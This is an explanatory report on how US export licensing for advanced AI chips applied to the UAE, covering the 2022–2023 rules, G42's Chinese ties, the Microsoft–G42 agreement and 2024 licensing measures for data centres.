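# How US policy on UAE access to AI chips changed between the Biden and Trump administrations

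## How US export licensing for AI chips works, and where the UAE stood

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, chiefly those of the American company Nvidia, to keep them from China. In 2023 it extended the restriction to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), requiring exporters to get a government licence to send such chips to buyers there. By July 2026 the UAE government, two Emirati AI companies and eight American ones could import these chips into the UAE without a licence, but sales to other buyers there still required one.

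The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, took these steps. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for exporting goods that have both civil and military uses. The act, as codified in the U.S. Code, has the Commerce Secretary act on behalf of the president and in consultation with the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. BIS can change a country's treatment by publishing a rule, without a vote in Congress, and the act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments first. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs concluded in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that Washington can revise the UAE's status quickly and at any time.

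An exporter works out whether a sale needs a licence by checking the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Sensitive items appear on the Commerce Control List, each under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips have the number 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them have 4A090. After the first sale, moving a chip from one foreign country to another, or handing it to a different company in the same country, can need a licence too. Nvidia's AI chips are made mostly in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority even over those that never pass through the United States. It does so through "foreign direct product" rules, which cover certain goods that manufacturers abroad make with US technology or software.

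### The October 2022 controls on China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created 3A090, the export-control entry for advanced AI chips, with China in mind, and every later decision on the UAE refers back to it. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a licence to send these chips, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS would normally refuse. The rule also covered items bound for Chinese supercomputers, equipment for making advanced chips, and American help with advanced chipmaking in China. It tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties subject to extra licensing requirements.

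BIS gave military reasons first. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and monitor its own citizens without regard for basic rights. On chipmaking, it also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research to the defence industry, made it hard to tell which goods would end up in military programmes. This difficulty helps explain why BIS controlled exports of a whole class of chips to all of China instead of continuing to rely on naming individual buyers.

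In 2022 this chip requirement applied only to China. Suppliers that could not sell a chip to a company in Beijing could still sell it to a data centre in a third country. Someone might then ship the chip to China (diversion), or the data centre might rent its computing time to a Chinese firm over a network (remote access). Most of the security argument about the UAE is about how likely diversion and remote access are, and whether anyone would notice.

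### How BIS measures a chip

The 3A090 entry contains no brand names. It sets a performance level, and any chip at or above it falls under the control. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

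added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second. In such a step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their data sheets. An exporter can therefore usually take the advertised speed, which already includes the doubling, and multiply it by the bit length.

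Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so raw speed would overstate the performance of a chip that works only on short ones. Multiplying speed by bit length corrects for this. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800, which is the threshold. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts.

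Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% above the threshold. Its successor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS counts only the speed for ordinary, "dense" calculations.

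A chip with a much lower TPP can also fall under the control if it packs its performance into a small area. BIS calculates "performance density" by dividing TPP by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600, a third of the threshold, is covered if its density is at least 5.92, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. The law firm O'Melveny explained in *United States Further Expands Restrictions on Exports of Advanced Computing Chips* (2023) that without the density test, a buyer could simply install more of the weaker chips. A second paragraph of the entry, 3A090.b, covers a band of less powerful chips on somewhat easier terms.

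BIS introduced this version in October 2023, dropping an earlier test of connection speed. The 2022 version had applied only to chips that met the 4,800 mark and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A designer could therefore avoid the control by slowing a chip's connections, without reducing its computing power.

### Licence requirements, review policies, exceptions and bans

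A licence requirement means that an exporter must ask for permission. How much trade it stops depends on the policy officials use to review applications. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they have a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they have no default. Under a presumption of denial, the default is refusal. This comes close to a ban in practice, but the exporter can still apply and officials can still approve the application.

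Under the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export 3A090 chips to either the UAE or China, with a presumption of approval for the UAE and a presumption of denial for China. The presumption of denial also applied to buyers in the UAE whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, such as the Abu Dhabi branch of a Chinese cloud company. BIS can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but exporters still had to apply for a licence.

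*Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Departments of Defense, State and Energy to review any license application submitted to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS controls AI chips for reasons of "regional stability", which mainly concerns Defense and State; Energy concentrates on nuclear matters. BIS has nine days from registering an application to decide it, return it or refer it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that still objects can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the president.

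On paper, BIS must resolve a license application within 90 days or the application goes to the president. But the clock stops while BIS checks the buyer's identity and reliability, while the applicant negotiates conditions, and, if certain deadlines are met, while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the goods. Even an application with a presumption of approval can therefore wait for months without anyone refusing it. The pause for government assurances also gives US officials leverage over the buyer's country as well as the buyer.

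A licence, once granted, covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR to export a controlled item without applying for a licence, provided the exporter meets stated conditions. These may include a limit on value, a written assurance from the recipient or a notification to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Each entry on the control list shows which of the main exceptions apply to it, and few apply to 3A090. The 2023 entry rules out the exceptions for low-value shipments and for general trade with friendly countries. It allows one for chips above the threshold that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the fastest gaming cards, and for the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) split that exception in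 two, and one half let exporters send specified items to countries in the UAE's position without notifying BIS. An H100 for a data centre did not qualify for the exception before or after the split.

### Country groups and the UAE's mixed position

The EAR sorts destinations into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several at once. These are the ones that matter for the UAE:

| Group | Meaning | UAE before July 2026 |
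|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Favoured partners, with the widest access to licence exceptions | No |
| B | General group, open to a range of licence exceptions | Yes |
| D:1 | National security concern | No |
| D:3 | Chemical and biological weapons concern | Yes |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Yes |
| D:5 | US arms embargo; includes China | No |

Because the UAE was in Group B, exporters could send certain national-security items there without a licence, along with low-value shipments of others. They could also send some controlled software and technology if the recipient gave a written assurance about re-export. BIS described these benefits in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the Federal Register rule that changed the UAE's position in July 2026.

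The UAE's listing in D:3 and D:4 removed other licence exceptions, mostly for items that could be used in missiles or in chemical and biological weapons. For example, BIS said an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone under missile controls at a defence trade show in the UAE. The exceptions for shipments to cooperating governments and for certain re-exports were generally unavailable too. Under D:4, an item that otherwise needed no licence could require one if the buyer meant it for a rocket or drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more, and Americans faced limits on supporting such programmes in the UAE.

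The UAE's D:4 listing dated from worries about missiles, but it came to govern the country's access to Nvidia's processors because of how BIS chose the countries for its 2023 rule. BIS used its existing country groups instead of drawing up a new list of places from which chips might leak to China. It applied the license requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that were also in A:5 or in A:6, another group of partners. The UAE was in D:4 and in neither A group, so the requirement covered it. Its group B benefits did not help, because the entry for AI chips excluded the relevant license exceptions. When BIS moved the UAE to A:5 in July 2026, it also added the country to the chip rule by name, so leaving D:4 would not by itself have freed the UAE from the requirement.

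### G42 and the UAE's plans

The main Emirati buyer of these chips has been G42 (Group 42 Holding), an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has called advanced open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Its subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud business. G42's past links with Chinese firms made US officials wary of it, and much of the bargaining over chips concerned this company.

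The UAE wants to sell computing to the rest of the world. In October 2026, G42's chief, Xiao, presented AI services as a possible national export, to be supplied from a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. G42 plans to build a one-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due to start in 2026. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) described the project as the largest computing centre outside the United States.

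The UAE promotes itself as a trade hub, which US officials see as both a benefit and a risk. In the July 2026 rule, BIS called the country a critical commercial and logistics hub and the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. BIS also said that it keeps an export control officer there and works with Emirati authorities to stop illicit buyers from diverting sensitive goods through the same trade routes. A computing hub raises a similar problem but leaves less to inspect, because customers abroad can use the chips remotely without any goods crossing a border.

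## The 2023 licence requirement for the Middle East

The United States extended its AI chip controls to the Middle East in two steps. Between May and July 2023, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers abroad, including some in the Middle East. In October 2023, BIS published a rule that applied to all exporters and extended the licence requirement from China to more than 40 other countries, including the UAE.

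### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but it can also do so by letter. Several sections of Part 744 of the EAR, which deals with dangerous uses and users, allow BIS to "inform" a company that certain exports need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a restricted use or user, such as a weapons programme or a hostile military. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. A company that has received one breaks the law if it ships without a licence, just as it would under a published rule. The letter does not bind competitors, even those selling similar chips, so BIS has to write to each supplier separately.

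Letters are quick, and BIS can tailor them to particular products and customers. But BIS does not publish them, so buyers, rival exporters and foreign governments usually learn of one only if the recipient discloses it. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed a letter about sales of the same two chips to China, and BIS issued a general rule on China that October. In 2023 BIS again sent a letter first and issued a general rule later.

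Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly report to the US stock market regulator, dated 28 August 2023, that the government had told it of an additional licensing requirement during its second fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 July. The requirement applied to a "subset" of A100 and H100 products going to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East", according to the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*.

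Nvidia did not specify which chip versions, customers or countries it meant. Its wording could also include places outside the Middle East. The letter probably covered the UAE, which was already a keen buyer of AI chips, but the disclosure does not establish this. Nvidia named the UAE only when it described the October rule.

The requirement affected only a small part of Nvidia's sales. Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* put the company's sales for the quarter at $13.5 billion, most of it from the United States, China and Taiwan. All other countries, including those in the Middle East, accounted for 13.9%, or about $1.9 billion. Nvidia said the requirement did not affect "a meaningful portion of our revenue", according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia’s AI chips hit with new curbs for export*.

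Nvidia's rival AMD reportedly received a letter with similar restrictions, but the evidence for this is weaker. OODA Loop, citing Reuters, attributed the claim to one unnamed person.

Nvidia gave no reason for the new requirement in its filing. Arab News cited the risk of "military end use" in China, but officials had given Nvidia that reason a year earlier, for the 2022 restrictions. BIS had not yet explained the new requirement in public, so journalists inferred its purpose. Lin's *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia* relayed the Guardian's account that Washington wanted to stop buyers from reselling the chips to China, where they were turning up on the black market. DW's *US-China 'tech war'* suggested that chips might leak through Gulf states because those states had grown closer to China. It gave the example of Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of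 Science and Technology, which had many Chinese students and teachers and was due to receive 3,000 H100s.

### The October rule and the missile list

BIS announced the rule on 17 October 2023, effective 17 November. It applied to the UAE because the country was in D:4, the missile technology list, and in neither of the exempt partner groups.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the added countries, including the UAE, were in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 because of national security concerns, missile proliferation or a US arms embargo. But it required licences for the chips because they might be re-exported from these countries to China or Macau.

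Israel was also in D:4, but the new requirement did not apply to it because it was in the partner group A:6 as well. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors filed on the day of the announcement, said the affected countries included Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam but not Israel. Nvidia repeated that list in November in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*.

The October rule covered more products than the letter. Nvidia listed seven: the A100 and H100; the A800 and H800, versions it had made for China; the L40 and L40S, two other data-centre chips; and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Nvidia's DGX and HGX computers, which contain such chips, also needed a licence.

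BIS also extended its "foreign direct product" rule for advanced chips to the same countries. Without that step, an exporter might have avoided the licence requirement by shipping foreign-made chips straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. Transferring the chips between companies within the UAE now required a licence too. Exporters had to put the chips' classification on the commercial invoice so that recipients abroad could tell that the chips were controlled.

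### The reasons officials gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for adding countries. The first was to stop chips from being diverted to China through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The second was Chinese companies' access to the chips outside China. BIS cited credible public reporting that these companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and were using and running data centres abroad that contained them. Both reasons reflected the concern that had led to the 2022 controls, that China would use the chips to train AI models for its military.

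These explanations were close to what the newspapers had guessed in the summer. They concerned third countries in general, and BIS did not single out the UAE or cite a case of diversion from it. How well founded the fear of diversion was in the UAE's case is disputed.

A licence requirement gives officials more control over who buys chips than over who uses them. To get a licence, an exporter has to tell officials who the buyer is and how many chips it wants, and officials can refuse or attach conditions before anything ships. But when a Chinese firm rents computing time in an Emirati data centre, no chip is exported, so the rental doesn't need a chip export licence. BIS could influence such rentals only indirectly, by considering a data centre's likely customers when its owner sought chips, or by restricting customers as a condition of the licence.

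BIS recognised that this left a gap. In the same rule, it asked cloud companies what further regulation might be needed, including "know your customer" checks, which would require them to identify who rents their machines. It also asked how they could tell that a customer was developing a large AI model with dangerous capabilities.

### How officials were to judge applications

The presumption of approval covered most buyers in the UAE. The presumption of denial applied to those with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or any D:5 (arms-embargo) country, including China. The letters sent that summer had come with no published review policy, so the rule made it clearer to Emirati buyers how licence applications for their chips would be reviewed.

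The test did not cover other Chinese connections. G42 was headquartered in Abu Dhabi and had no Chinese parent, so approval was the default regardless of its dealings with Chinese suppliers or partners. A Chinese-owned company in Abu Dhabi faced the presumption of denial even if all its customers were Emirati. Officials who worried about a company like G42 therefore had to argue against individual applications or press for conditions on approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security was unsure how well the test would work, and invited comments on how to define a company's headquarters and whether exporters could find out enough about a foreign buyer's ownership to apply the definition.

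BIS also required a licence for exports to countries outside the D groups when the exporter knew that the chips were going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Without this control, a Chinese cloud company refused chips in the UAE might have tried to build its data centre in one of those countries. BIS wrote that Chinese firms could otherwise set up servers in other countries and continue to train their AI models on them.

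### Whether this amounted to a hold

"Ban", the word in Lin's headline, is too strong for either step, as is "hold" if it means that Washington had stopped the trade. On 31 August a Commerce Department spokesperson said that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East", Fox News reported. That was consistent with the letters, since a company that needs a licence may still get one. But the department did not directly address the licence requirements, as Al-Monitor's *US denies it had 'blocked' AI chip sales* (2023) pointed out. The Reuters reporter Nellis noted that neither Nvidia nor AMD had said whether it had been refused a licence for the region.

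What the October rule forbade was sending the controlled chips without authorisation. Its effect on a shipment to the UAE depended on the chip, the buyer and the final destination:

| Shipment | Treatment under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|
| H100s for an Emirati company's data centre | Needs a licence; approval is the default |
| H100s for the UAE branch of a Chinese company | Needs a licence; denial is the default |
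| RTX 4090 gaming cards for a civilian Emirati buyer | Can go under a licence exception, with a written purchase order |
| H100s that a US company tests or distributes in the UAE for final use in Germany | Can go under a temporary general licence until the end of 2025 |
| Chips below all the performance thresholds | Need no licence under this control |

An exporter using the exception for gaming cards had to notify BIS before shipping to China, but not before shipping to an Emirati buyer. The exception did not cover military buyers or uses.

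The temporary general licence was a standing permission meant to protect supply chains. It let companies assemble, test and distribute controlled chips in the affected countries if the final users were elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the UAE could not use it, so it did little for Emirati firms that wanted to trade in the chips.

The immediate effect of the requirement on H100 shipments to Emirati data centres was delay and uncertainty. Nvidia told investors in October that it might seek licences for its customers but had no assurance that the government would grant them or act on a request "in a timely manner". It warned that it might have to move some operations out of the affected countries. It did not expect a meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand was strong worldwide.

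By November, Nvidia's forecast for the affected countries had worsened. Fortune (2023) reported that the company expected sales there to fall significantly that quarter, though growth elsewhere would more than make up for it. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said Nvidia was working with customers in China and the Middle East to get permission for some products, and on "solutions" that would not trigger the restrictions. The forecast combined China, where licences were denied by default, with countries such as the UAE, where they were approved by default, so it is poor evidence of how much the rule cut Emirati purchases. It does suggest a delay mattered less to Nvidia than to a Gulf buyer, since Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere in the meantime.

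The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the wider licence requirement to produce about 200 extra applications a year, which is not many for more than 40 countries, although a single application can cover a large order. It is unclear how many of these came from the UAE, or how many chips reached the country under licence in late 2023. Nvidia did not report its Middle Eastern revenue separately. When a commenter asked for figures on pending, refused and conditional licences under the 2022 controls, BIS answered that the law requires it to withhold certain categories of information unless release is in the national interest.

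Public evidence from 2023 shows that exporters needed a licence to send AI chips to the UAE, and that one supplier was still seeking permission in November. It does not show a general refusal to allow these exports. Licensing for the Gulf slowed in 2024.

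## Security assurances as the condition for chips in 2024

The October 2023 rule made approval the default for most Emirati buyers and did not require them to give up Chinese equipment or investments. The Biden administration still obtained such commitments in 2024, because it controlled the timing and conditions of each licence. Most of the bargaining concerned G42.

Much of the discussion about security assurances took place in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the CIA had sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess whether the United States could trust G42 with its technology. The Jerusalem Post's summary said Emirati officials learned through him what changes Washington expected before it would let the company have sensitive technology. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* added that he hinted to the Emiratis when US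 intelligence found possible problems with G42's Chinese links, so that they could address them. Both accounts rely on the Journal's report.

The commitments made in this period differ in who can enforce them:

| Commitment | Who makes it, and to whom | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | A company, to the public | No one in court |
| Contract | One company, to another | The other company, in court or arbitration |
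| Government assurance | One government, to another | No court; the other government can withdraw its cooperation |
| Licence condition | The licence holder, to BIS | BIS, which can revoke the licence and penalise violations |

US officials could respond to a breach of any of these assurances by refusing the next licence. That threat works only while the buyer wants more chips, and refusing a licence does not recover those already delivered.

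### G42's Chinese links and what it said it gave up

G42 was founded in 2018. Its companies apply AI to energy, health care and geospatial intelligence, and it has bought stakes in foreign technology firms through an investment arm, according to the Middle East Institute. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

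On 27 November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden officials had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies. These included Huawei, a telecoms firm under US sanctions that had provided G42's technology infrastructure. The CIA had also produced a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, according to Fortune's summary (2023). The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner* named CIA Director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo among the officials who led the talks. Officials had raised the possibility of sanctions on G42.

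G42 responded within days. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reported on 7 December that the company had sided with the United States in the technology contest with China. Xiao had told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware, and Al-Monitor (2023) reported that it was doing so to keep its access to US-made chips.

This did not satisfy Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a letter of 3 January 2024, he asked Raimondo to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies, and that it had active relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genetics company whose subsidiaries BIS had put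 on the list in March 2023. He also tied Xiao to DarkMatter, an Emirati spyware maker. He warned that without restrictions, G42 might divert US hardware to its affiliates in China.

On 11 January, G42 denied the alleged connections to China's government and military industry. In February it said it was selling its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Gallagher said he was glad to see G42 "reduce its investment exposure", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

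After the sale, G42 no longer owned the shares, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, still oversaw them. Bloomberg later found that a fund he oversaw had taken over the investments, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted. His private investment firm is also G42's parent company.

It is less clear when G42 removed its Huawei equipment. In December 2023, Xiao promised to phase out Chinese hardware. In April 2024, Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reported that G42 "will strip" Huawei equipment from its systems. Yet in late May, The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024), citing Politico, described the company as having only "signaled a willingness" to replace it. NDTV's 2026 account reports that G42 removed the equipment "later" but gives no date. G42 probably removed at least some of it, but no published inspection shows how much remained when the first chips arrived.

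A more serious allegation surfaced in 2025, when the Financial Times reported that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei and then to China's military. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, called the report of G42's involvement unconfirmed. If the report is true, the danger officials described in 2023 was more than hypothetical in G42's case.

### The Microsoft agreement

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The investment was backed by a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which set security rules for the technology the two companies would share.

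Only G42 and Microsoft are parties to the agreement, despite its name. The US and Emirati governments advised on it, and it requires each company to give security assurances to its home government. But the two governments had "no direct agreement" on transfers of sensitive technology, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters article based on an interview with Smith and carried by Free Malaysia Today.

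The companies have disclosed some of the duties. G42 must carry out "know your customer" checks and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with Microsoft's technology. US regulators had proposed a similar rule for cloud companies but had not brought it into force, so the contract went further than the law. G42 must also comply with US regulations as they change.

It is less clear whether the deal required G42 to remove Chinese equipment. Axios mentioned the removal of Huawei hardware in its account of the deal, but Microsoft's announcement did not. Microsoft said G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That would reduce G42's need for Chinese suppliers but would not ban their equipment.

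Smith said the companies also still had to work out how to protect the most sensitive technology, "model weights", which are the numbers an AI model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Operators could not keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and Smith thought promising methods for doing so were at least a year away. One option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with its own entry restrictions.

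Microsoft later wrote that it and G42 had built a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards. It said the agreement held both companies to US standards or better in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and customer checks. NDTV reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to outside compliance checks. Neither Microsoft nor NDTV identified the auditor or said whether US officials would see the results.

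If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. It could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts, which makes the contract easier to enforce than a public promise. But only Microsoft can decide to act, and it is also G42's shareholder, supplier and business partner. A US official who suspected a breach could delay a licence or press Microsoft to act, but could not bring the case.

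The text of the agreement, the size of the penalties and the detailed safeguards remain unpublished. The administration's approval rested partly on what Smith called "informal" provisions under which Raimondo would let the deal proceed. He said that with her "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something".

Explaining what the administration wanted from the deal, Raimondo told the New York Times that on emerging technology "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called Microsoft's arrival as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development" (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). On this view, the licence requirement both protected the chips and gave Washington a way to pull an Emirati company out of China's technology network.

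Some members of Congress doubted that the safeguards were adequate. They focused on the deal's second phase, in which Microsoft might send G42 advanced chips and model weights. The chips would have needed a licence, but no US regulation then restricted the export of AI models, so the contract would have had to protect the weights.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) set out these objections in a letter of 10 July to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, signed it with John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher at the select committee. They wrote that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology in the first phase, and that the second phase needed "significantly more robust national security guard rails". They asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state before the company received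 any technology, services or research. They also noted that the UAE's president had just visited Beijing and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

Microsoft says it consulted members of Congress and staff from both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response. That account is compatible with McCaul's complaint in May that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing.

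Smith told Reuters that the process would probably end in rules "applicable broadly and not just to Microsoft and G42". When BIS issued its country quotas in January 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said they could be seen as the Microsoft–G42 deal turned into a general framework (quoted in Pasquali, 2025, *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities*).

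### The slowdown in large licences

While these talks went on, Bloomberg reported in late May 2024 that US officials had slowed licensing of large AI chip shipments to the Middle East while they carried out a national security review of AI development in the region. Over the previous several weeks, officials had delayed applications or left them unanswered, according to a version of the report carried by AJOT, a transport trade publication. One unnamed source told Bloomberg that the affected sales included some to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

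The review was meant to give the US government time to develop a strategy for the use of advanced chips abroad. This included negotiating who would manage and guard the data centres where companies trained AI models. Remote access by Chinese firms was again one of the concerns.

Bloomberg's sources said that there was no concrete definition of a "large" shipment and that no one knew how long the review would last. They did not explain the lack of a definition, but the most likely reason is that the slowdown was a practice within the existing licensing system, not a new rule. The 2023 rule set a precise threshold for a chip's performance but none for the number of chips in an order, so officials had no legal threshold for size to apply. They also had little need for one because they could consider each application separately. Publishing a number might have encouraged buyers to split their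 orders to stay below it. BIS first set numerical limits on quantity in the January 2025 quotas.

Because of this vagueness, an Emirati company planning a data centre could not tell whether a smaller order would be approved faster, or what assurances would get a larger one approved. Approval was still the default, but that did little to help a company whose application officials left undecided.

The Commerce Department neither confirmed nor denied the slowdown. It said its highest priority was "protecting national security" and that it reviewed applications thoroughly with other departments. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the department, had visited the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait earlier that month. One person familiar with her visit said she had indicated that cooperation with the UAE on chip controls was progressing.

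The delay gave Washington leverage. Bloomberg described the ability to secure export licences as a major part of the negotiations over Microsoft's investment. Top officials and companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia had said they would meet US requests to keep Chinese supply chains separate or drop Chinese technology altogether. It is uncertain how much the delay contributed to those offers, because G42 had begun making its promises months earlier. The delay also affected US companies. In a September interview with the Financial Times, cited by Axios, Smith was still asking the government for "clarity and consistency" on export controls.

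### The September 2024 statement and defence designation

On 23 September 2024, Joe Biden received Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan at the White House, the first visit to Washington by a UAE president. Until then, the published security commitments had come mainly from companies, but now the two governments themselves endorsed a set of principles.

Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoon endorsed principles for cooperation on AI in the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The governments said they intended to align their rules on AI, protect advanced technologies and cooperate on cybersecurity. The most relevant commitment for chip buyers was to support "efficient licensing" for secure AI infrastructure. This addressed the Gulf's complaint about delays, but the statement set no number of chips, deadline for decisions or specific security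 requirements.

The US and UAE presidents told their officials to draw up a memorandum of understanding on AI between the two governments, with a "High-Level Mechanism" to oversee the work. This was closer to a plan for an assurance than an actual assurance. Until the memorandum was written, US officials had no published text they could cite to hold the UAE to a particular safeguard.

Sheikh Tahnoon's two roles also complicated the UAE government's assurances about G42. He signed the statement as national security adviser while chairing G42, the company that most wanted the chips. US officials could expect him to have the power to make G42 comply, but they could not treat his government's word as independent of the company's interests.

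The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024) welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 and referred to safeguards protecting both countries' national security, but did not list them. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Call* (2024), on his 2 October call with the UAE's president, mentioned "important understandings" on AI reached during the visit. These may have been no more than the published principles. If the governments had agreed on anything more specific, they did not publish it.

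Biden also named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India then shared. The status allowed closer joint training, exercises and other military cooperation. The two countries also reached a framework agreement on defence trade and on improving their forces' ability to work together, according to the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register.

The designation did not remove the UAE from Country Group D:4 or lift the licence requirement. It mattered for chips politically, by making it harder to argue that the UAE was too risky a partner for advanced US technology. BIS cited it in 2026 when explaining why the country deserved better treatment.

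### Validated end user status for data centres

A week after the visit, BIS offered data centres a way to get chips without a licence for each order. It already had a "validated end user" programme for companies in China and India, in which it vetted a buyer once and suppliers could then ship to that buyer under a standing permission. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2024), effective 2 October, BIS opened a version for data centres in any country, including the UAE, where the advanced chips needed a licence, unless the country was under a US arms embargo.

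The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the change as a benefit to business as well as a security measure. In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), it said that once operators had met strict requirements "up front", exporters would no longer need multiple individual licences. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would decide each application.

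The requirements covered much the same ground as the talks with G42, but this time BIS published them. An applicant had to submit:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented this
- an account of its ties to governments, armed forces and companies on the Entity List
- its plans for guarding the building, vetting staff, controlling who could log in and responding to security incidents
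- an estimate of how much computing power each type of use would need
- a supply-chain plan to keep out Chinese equipment and Chinese vendors

The company also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. BIS wrote that the applicant's national government would need to give the Commerce and State departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, though the press release said only that the programme "may include" such assurances. If the committee relied on an assurance and the government broke it, BIS could suspend or revoke the data centre's status.

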